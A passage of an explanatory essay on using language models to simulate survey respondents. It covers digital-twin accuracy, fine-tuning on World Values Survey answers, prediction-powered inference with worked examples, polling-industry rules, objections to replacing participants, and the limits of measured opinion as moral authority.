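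Jia and colleagues also grouped the real people by their answers, did the same for the twins, and compared the two groupings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Of the 12 combinations of model and personal information, 11 scored 0.011 or less and the best scored 0.133. This is a demanding test because people seldom fall into sharply separate groups. Still, a researcher who used the twins to look for types of Dutch voter would probably find the wrong ones.

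The study doesn't fully rule out leakage. It split each person's record at 2023, but the models' training text continued well beyond that year and may have included published results about Dutch opinion. The twins were also based on unusually good data, because Jia and colleagues gave priority to people who had answered many questions.

Unpublished studies offer a cleaner test. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), another version of the Columbia study, combined replications with newly designed experiments. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. The squared error is about 0.12 times the variance between people. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n times that variance, so the twins were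 about as accurate as a survey of eight people, which Peng and colleagues round to ten.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If a model fails these tests, a researcher can train it further, or fine-tune it, on real survey answers. Cao and colleagues did this with seven open models, adjusting each one so that the probability it gave each answer came closer to the percentage of people who chose that answer. They trained on 150 questions and 46 countries, and held back other questions and countries for testing, including Kenya and seven other African countries. The table shows the similarity scores for the post-trained version of Llama 3.

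| Test | Before fine-tuning | After, with a wrong country named | After, with the right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

Fine-tuning helped in every case, but about three quarters of the gain for African countries on familiar questions remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer these questions. It had also learned something about how countries differ, since naming the right country now clearly improved its predictions. But those predictions still varied less from country to country than the real answers did.

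Predicting answers to new questions was harder than predicting answers from new countries. A fine-tuned model may therefore be more useful for estimating how a 47th country would answer a question already asked in 46 than for estimating how all of them would answer a new one. Whether this holds for divorce is unknown, because Cao and colleagues used the questions on religious and ethical values for validation during training and left them out of the final tests.

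Training a model to answer as individuals can also remove disagreement. Ziaei fine-tuned Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 answers from the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. The study measured how much human variation remained:

spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

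Accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the average spread retained fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The spread retained was between 0.70 and 0.87 for the five Western countries, 0.25 for Kenya and 0.11 for Nigeria. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, Kenyans gave widely varying answers that averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale, but the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. GPT-4o did the same without fine-tuning on the survey, so fine-tuning was not the only cause.

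The usual goal of training explains part of the loss of spread. Suppose 60% of people with a certain description choose one answer and 40% choose another, and a model's reward is the share of people who gave its answer. A model that copies the human split gets an average reward of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives the majority answer gets 0.60. When Ziaei trained a smaller model with this kind of reward, the spread retained fell to 0.21.

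But this cannot be the whole explanation. Ziaei calculated that a predictor that made the best single guess from each description would keep about 0.31 of the spread on average, and the figures for Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria were all lower. Sampling more randomly barely helped. Taking 5% of the answers from a different model raised Kenya's figure from 0.25 to 0.37, although this may add variety to the wrong people's answers.

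### Correction with a small human sample

A researcher can also leave the model as it is, survey a small number of people, and use their answers to estimate the model's error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For an average or a percentage, the formula is:

corrected estimate = average prediction for N simulated respondents + average of (real answer − prediction) for n real people

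The calculation itself is much older. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to survey statisticians of the 1970s, and Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the connection. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply it to language models. They treat people's answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations".

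Suppose a researcher has a language model simulate 10,000 Kenyans, and 62% of them agree that divorce is sometimes justified. She also interviews 500 real Kenyans, of whom 48% agree. She then gives the model each interviewee's traits, without their answer, and it predicts that 60% of them will agree. The model's estimate is 12 points too high for these people, so she subtracts 12 from 62 and gets a corrected estimate of 50%.

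The estimate's uncertainty has two parts:

variance = variance of (real answer − prediction) / n + variance of predictions / N

Count "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0. If the model gets 25% of the interviewees wrong, the variance of the differences is 0.25 − 0.12², or 0.2356. The variance of the predictions is 0.62 × 0.38, which happens to be 0.2356 too. The standard error is then:

√(0.2356 / 500 + 0.2356 / 10,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

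The 500 interviews alone would give √(0.48 × 0.52 / 500), which is also 2.2 points. The 10,000 simulated respondents have added practically nothing.

Suppose the model gets only 14% of the interviewees wrong but is still 12 points too high overall. The corrected estimate is again 50%, but the variance of the differences falls to 0.1256 and the standard error to about 1.7 points. A survey without a model would need about 900 people to be this precise. The improvement comes entirely from better predictions of individual answers, because the model's overall bias is unchanged.

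A researcher can do better by relying less on a weak model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight, λ, which the method chooses from the data:

corrected estimate = average real answer + λ × (average prediction for simulated respondents − average prediction for real people)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. In the example, the best λ is about 0.5 when the model gets 25% of people wrong, so the estimate is 48 + 0.5 × 2, or 49%.

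| Share of people the model gets wrong | Standard error with λ = 1 | Equivalent number of interviews | Standard error with the best λ | Equivalent number of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 points | 500 | 1.9 points | 670 |
| 14% | 1.7 points | 900 | 1.5 points | 1,060 |

Simulating more people would hardly change these figures. With a million simulated respondents instead of 10,000, the standard error in the 14% case with λ = 1 would fall only from 1.66 to 1.59 points. If N is very large and λ is well chosen, the equivalent number of interviews is approximately:

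n / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. The correlation must be about 0.71 for the predictions to double the effective number of interviews. For the Columbia twins, it averaged only about 0.2. At that level, 500 interviews combined with predictions are about as informative as 520 interviews alone.

Gains in practice have also been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the result was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of at most 14%, using 100 human answers as its benchmark. Better models should increase these gains, but people's inconsistency limits how large they can get.

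### What the correction requires

The correction removes bias only if the model's predictions are independent of the people used to measure its error. A model fine-tuned on the 500 interviewees would probably predict their answers better than those of other Kenyans, so the correction would be too small. The researcher could fine-tune on half the interviews and use the other half for the correction, or do this twice, swapping the halves, and combine the results. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites Krsteski and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning and correction complement each other.

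A correction for the whole country can also be wrong for groups within it. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of people in towns and 74% in the countryside will agree, while the true figures are 45% and 55%. If the groups are the same size, the model is 12 points too high on average. Subtracting 12 from both gives 38% and 62%. This corrects the national figure, but the gap between town and countryside is still 24 points, when the true gap is 10. Mozer shows that more interviews don't remove this kind of bias. The researcher has to estimate a separate correction for each group, which leaves her with only 250 interviews for each.

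The interviewees must also represent the population, and the simulated respondents must have the same mix of traits. If all 500 interviewees were students in Nairobi, the correction would estimate the model's error only for those students. The safest way to get representative interviewees is a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that combine the correction with weights for people who are over- or under-represented. These methods help only if the researcher has recorded the traits that matter.

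She also can't safely use a correction from Tanzania or an earlier year, because the model's error may have been different in those cases. A model of opinion in 1913 can't be corrected this way because the people whose opinions it estimates can no longer be interviewed. The method doesn't apply directly to a word embedding, which makes no predictions for individual people.

Good samples of people are scarcest where models most need correcting. The Netherlands has a standing survey panel open to researchers, and models are trained on plenty of text from Western Europe. For a Kenyan community whose language has little presence online, a researcher might have to find and interview 500 people herself. If a model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.2, adding those predictions would improve her estimate about as much as 20 more interviews.

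## What could the results legitimately be used for?

The accuracy a measurement needs depends on what someone wants to claim with it. A claim about newspapers needs much less evidence than a claim about their readers, even if both rest on the same score.

| Use | What the claim is about | Answers needed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Describing texts | The texts themselves | None |
| Auditing a model | One version of one model | None, unless the auditor compares the model with a population |
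| Drafting hypotheses and pretesting questionnaires | What to ask people | A survey or experiment afterwards |
| Estimating public opinion | A living population | A check against that population's own answers |

A media researcher with every article that two Nairobi newspapers published last year could use the results to compare how closely each paper links divorce with blame. The writers don't have to represent the wider population, because she is describing only the articles. She would need different evidence to say that a paper's readers blame divorced people. Her score must change little when she uses other seed words, retrains the model or controls for word frequency. If she is wrong, one paper gets a reputation it doesn't deserve, but its editor can point to the articles and dispute the finding.

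An audit can also be done without survey data. A legal-aid charity that wants to offer a chatbot to women considering divorce could write several hundred questions like those its clients ask, in English and Swahili, and count how often the chatbot urges reconciliation when a question mentions violence. The charity would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model. It should tolerate some false alarms, because losing a useful tool is less harmful than missing a fault that could send a woman back to a violent husband. Much of the research on chatbots' values is most reliable when read as an audit. For example, an employer who screens applicants with a language model needs to know that it penalises African American English, whether or not Americans today share the stereotype.

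Simulated respondents are also useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes how researchers have a model fill in a survey many times to find broken question sequences and ambiguous wording. If a questionnaire asks everyone who is "not currently married" when they divorced, a simulated widow will expose the mistake, and the researcher can confirm it by reading the form. Missing the mistake would waste some interviews. But the model may give sensible answers to a question that confuses people with little schooling, so a test that finds no faults doesn't show that the wording is clear to everyone.

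Models can also suggest hypotheses, because researchers can later use people's answers to reject the bad ones. But a survey can't test a hypothesis that its questions leave out. In some Kenyan communities, a wife's family may have to return the bride price after a divorce. If a model attributes all disapproval of divorce to religion and a researcher builds her questionnaire around that, her survey won't show how much the bride price matters. Political parties run a similar risk with simulated focus groups, the subject of Karpas's (2026) interview *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. A party that tests twenty slogans on simulated voters and then the best five on real voters may discard a good slogan, but it is unlikely to adopt a terrible one.

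Estimating opinion is the most demanding use, because the model's answer is the final result. In 2026 a maternal health story on the news site Axios cited findings that most people trust their doctors and nurses. Weatherby and Recht point out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* (*The New York Times*, April 2026) that the findings came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru, which had surveyed no one. Axios later added a note saying so. If such a finding were wrong, health officials might decide that trust isn't a problem, and women who avoid clinics because they distrust the staff would go without care. Readers couldn't detect the error from the finding itself, because it is what most of them would expect.

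Checking a model on well-known questions isn't enough to rule out such errors. One digital-twin simulation that Verasight tested came within about 2 points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval rating and on voting for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

Simulated polls can also spoil an average of real ones. The poll aggregator 50+1 excludes them because averaging relies on different pollsters making partly different mistakes. If m polls each have a standard error s, and the correlation between any two polls' errors is ρ, then:

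standard error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

If ten polls each have a standard error of 3 points and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, as it might be for ten simulations that use the same model, the standard error of the average is 2.7 points, so the last nine polls add very little.

### The dead and the hard to reach

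A model trained only on old text can support claims about that text and suggest what to look for elsewhere, but nobody can check its estimate of what people thought in 1913 by asking them. If its output is harsher about divorced women than about divorced men, a historian could see whether letters and court petitions show the same double standard. Where they don't, the historian should trust the documents, which at least show what particular people wrote or did.

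Early opinion polls offer a partial check on estimates of past opinion. A method that reproduced poll results from the 1940s would deserve some trust for the 1920s, but less for 1913, because the relationship between print and opinion may have changed in between. A wrong answer about people who have died usually does less harm than one about a living population, because it can't affect their services or laws, but they also can't object to being misrepresented.

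The case for simulation is stronger for living people who are expensive or dangerous to interview. An aid agency may have to plan shelters for women in a war zone even if no one can survey them. Even in the United States, the rising cost of good polls has left some states and localities without reliable data, as Dimock (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*. If planners will otherwise guess, an imperfect estimate could be better than none.

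This argument is right if the agency knows how imperfect the estimate is. Suppose its staff guess that 50% of the women would use a shelter, and a model says 20%. If the two errors are independent and neither source leans in a known direction, the best combination is:

combined estimate = guess + w × (model − guess)

w = variance of the guess / (variance of the guess + variance of the model's error)

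Suppose the guess has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the model's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, w is 0.69 and the combined estimate is 29%. If the error's standard deviation is 30 points, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 44%. For 1,000 women, the agency would prepare 290 places in the first case and 440 in the second. If it assumed the smaller error when the larger one was correct, it could leave 150 women without a place.

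The agency could find out whether the model's error is nearer 10 points or 30 only by asking some of the women, which it hoped to avoid. The model's accuracy for groups that are easier to survey is a poor guide. Rothschild and colleagues think simulated answers are likely to be less accurate for populations that cost more to reach, and they single out marginalised groups and emotionally charged topics as weak points. Estimates are therefore probably least accurate, and hardest to check, for the groups where they would be most welcome.

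The choice is also rarely between a simulation and no information at all. The agency could talk to women who have already reached safety, or to local midwives. Neither group is a random sample, but the agency would know something about how each differs from the women it wants to help. Even a few interviews could be as useful as a simulation, since the digital twins in the Columbia study were about as accurate as a random sample of eight people.

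Researchers also propose using simulation to protect people. One proposal gives the example of experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal. A simulated experiment puts no volunteer at risk, but if the model is wrong, the first people to hear the harmful advice will be patients outside any trial, where harm may go unnoticed. The argument is stronger when researchers use simulation only to rule out bad options before a carefully supervised study.

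### Objections to replacing participants

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed using models in place of human participants. The stated aims were speed or scale (14 of the 16), lower cost (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting participants (six). Agnew and colleagues list several practical problems, including invented facts and poor coverage of minority views, but accept that better models may solve them. Their main objections would apply even to an accurate model.

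One objection to simulating research participants concerns inclusion and consent. Real participants can withhold data, drop out, express discontent or report misconduct to a regulator. A simulated participant can do none of this, and the community it is supposed to represent has no say in being simulated. Agnew and colleagues find it ironic that several proposals would simulate marginalised groups to remedy their exclusion. They suggest that researchers ask people whether they want to take part instead of assuming they don't.

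In a survey with random selection, any adult might be asked, and a respondent can give an answer that nobody expected. Polls still leave out most people, though. A survey of 1,000 Kenyans doesn't include tens of millions of others, and respondents can't choose the questions. The objection that models exclude people carries more weight for research in which participants help to design a service or a technology.

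The other objection is that researchers can't understand a model's answers the way they understand a person's. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that appears in a laboratory, nudges a computer mouse and happens to record a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference between two websites. The researcher can't conclude that the alien prefers the first website. When a human participant presses 2, the researcher assumes that she would do so for similar reasons in the participant's place, but she has no basis for assuming this about an alien or a language model. This is a good reason not to treat a model's answer as a report of an experience. It matters less for prediction, because a forecaster who has tested a model's answers against people's doesn't need to imagine being in the model's place.

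Crockett and Messeri, in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, warn that simulated participants could lead researchers to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. Psychologists have long drawn general conclusions from experiments on Western students, and simulated participants seem to offer an easy remedy. Suppose a laboratory simulates people from 60 countries and finds the same response to a moral dilemma in all of them. This would be strong evidence that the response is widespread if the samples were human, but if they all came from one model, it might only show that the model answers in much the same way whatever country the prompt names.

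*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a published reply, calls this critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes using models to replace participants from using them to make it easier to study a wider range of people. For example, a model could translate a questionnaire into several Kenyan languages or conduct the interviews. Rothschild and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI interviewers may suit topics that people hesitate to discuss candidly with another person. That could help with some hard-to-reach groups, although a woman hiding from her husband would need to know who can read her answers.

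*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct defence of simulation. Anthis and colleagues want simulations whose data researchers can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects", and they argue that the main obstacles, such as bias and too little diversity, are tractable. They think models are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. They answer the objections about accuracy with a research programme, but not the objection about inclusion. Because they require the data to be verifiable, someone must still collect human data for comparison. Their position is about how researchers could develop such simulations, and they leave most of the discussion of whether researchers should do so to an appendix.

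*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) takes the middle position that models can complement participants but not replace them. Anthis and colleagues currently recommend simulation mainly for exploratory work, so the two sides disagree less about what researchers should do now than about what better models would justify.

### The rules of polling organisations

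Pew Research Center surveys real people and doesn't use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Its researchers do use AI to write code and to sort respondents' open-ended answers into categories.

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the organisation's methods, defends the policy on scientific grounds, saying that simulations stereotype groups and understate disagreement. She also gives an ethical reason, which is that polls exist partly to give the public a voice. Kennedy accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says asking real people would remain a core principle of polling.

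AAPOR, the main American association of pollsters, regulates how researchers label and report simulated data but doesn't ban it. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, defines participants as human beings and says nobody should use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. Researchers who publish results must give the number of human responses, explain how they generated any artificial ones and make clear when a sample mixes the two. For the simulation that Axios cited, the number of human responses would have been zero. AAPOR's members commit to the code, but the association expects all pollsters to follow it.

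Rothschild and colleagues avoid the term "synthetic sample", because generating answers with a model doesn't involve sampling anyone. They consider completely replacing respondents riskier than filling gaps in human data, and pretesting less risky than either. They don't rule out replacement permanently, but say researchers have yet to agree on when, if ever, simulated answers can stand in for human ones.

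Weatherby and Recht, quoted in Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, argue that polling data has value only if it summarises the opinions of actual people, and that simulations will spread distrust. They also warn that simulated polls could influence opinion instead of reporting it. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a similar concern that AI will blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. If a simulated poll wrongly reports that most people accept divorce, some readers may become more accepting, and a later poll could then seem to confirm the original figure. Published polls of real people can also influence opinion, but they are at least based on what people said.

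Both sides have interests at stake. Tangermann reports that Aaru and similar companies are raising hundreds of millions of dollars. On the other side, NORC, which published *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, runs its own survey panel, and Pew's reputation depends on interviewing people. Labelling rules are useful whoever is right, because they let readers decide how much to trust a figure.

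### From approval to moral authority

Some systems give moral verdicts rather than only estimating what people approve of. The best-known example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented in 2021 in a paper now titled *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, largely from American crowd workers. A user could type in an action and get a short verdict. Its verdicts were that helping a friend is good but that helping a friend spread fake news is not. In the original tests, human checkers accepted up to 92% of its answers.

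Users soon found bad failures, such as Delphi approving of committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy", apparently because the pleasant ending outweighed the rest of the sentence. Few if any of the crowd workers would have agreed, so this was a measurement error that a better model could avoid.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi turns training data describing what some people judged into statements of what is right or wrong, a problem that greater accuracy would not solve. Combining many judgements into one answer also favours the majority and hides disagreement. They want work on machine ethics to focus on transparency, democratic values and clear accountability.

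Jiang and colleagues described their approach as descriptive, and the demonstration's website later warned users not to treat its answers as advice. But an answer like "This is rude" undermines that warning, because it encourages users to defer to it and leaves out whose judgement it is and how many people disagreed. "Seven in ten American crowd workers would call this rude" would include that information, and a survey could confirm or refute it.

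### What a perfect measurement would leave undecided

In the World Values Survey, Kenyans' average answer on whether a man can be justified in beating his wife was 3.44, where 1 means never. Even if researchers solved every problem of sampling, training and prompting, and a model that measured Kenyans' views perfectly confirmed that figure, the result would not give a lawmaker a reason to permit wife-beating. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the state should allow whatever enough people accept, and no measurement of attitudes can establish that premise. David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he noticed that writers moved from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

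Attitudes still matter to policy. A government that wants to protect wives by law needs to know how many people will resist the law and what might persuade them. For some decisions, such as the date of a public holiday, what people want may be the main consideration. Many people who think divorce is wrong may still want it to be legal, so an opinion about divorce shouldn't be treated as an opinion about divorce law.

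Even if a lawmaker wants only to follow public preferences, knowing all of them may not determine which law to choose. Suppose there are three possible divorce laws. One requires proof of fault, one requires both spouses' consent, and one allows either spouse to divorce on request. Three equally large groups rank them as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
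| Traditionalists | Fault | Consent | Request |
| Moderates | Consent | Request | Fault |
| Women's advocates | Request | Fault | Consent |

The advocates rank consent last because a violent husband could refuse it. Two of the three groups prefer fault to consent, two prefer consent to request, and two prefer request to fault. So whichever law the lawmaker chooses, two-thirds of the public would prefer one specific alternative to it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Choosing a rule to break the cycle is a political decision, and so is deciding whether people who might need a divorce should count for more than people who won't.

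A company choosing an AI system's values would face similar decisions. Kenyans, Indians and Swedes differ greatly in their views of divorce, so the company must first decide whose opinions matter. If its assistant copied the Kenyan percentages exactly, it would tell three in ten divorced Kenyan users that divorce is unacceptable. If the assistant always gave the most common view, it would ignore the minority. It could describe the disagreement without offering a view, but the company would then be choosing neutrality as a value. The company must also decide when to update the answer. Agnew and colleagues warn of "value lock-in", in which a model keeps expressing the attitudes of the period when it was trained. An assistant that still reflected Kenyan opinion in 2013 would condemn divorce far more often than Kenyans now do.

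Elections and referendums give a policy authority because people take part in them, so a prediction that the public would approve of a policy doesn't give it the same authority. Suppose a model could predict the result of a Kenyan referendum on divorce exactly, and the government cancelled the vote and enacted the predicted result. Kenyans would have the same law, but they would have lost the chance to campaign, change their minds or stay at home in protest. Agnew and colleagues note that prominent AI organisations have called for democratic participation in deciding how their systems behave. A company that consulted a simulated public instead might arrive at the same rules, but it couldn't claim that anyone had agreed to them.
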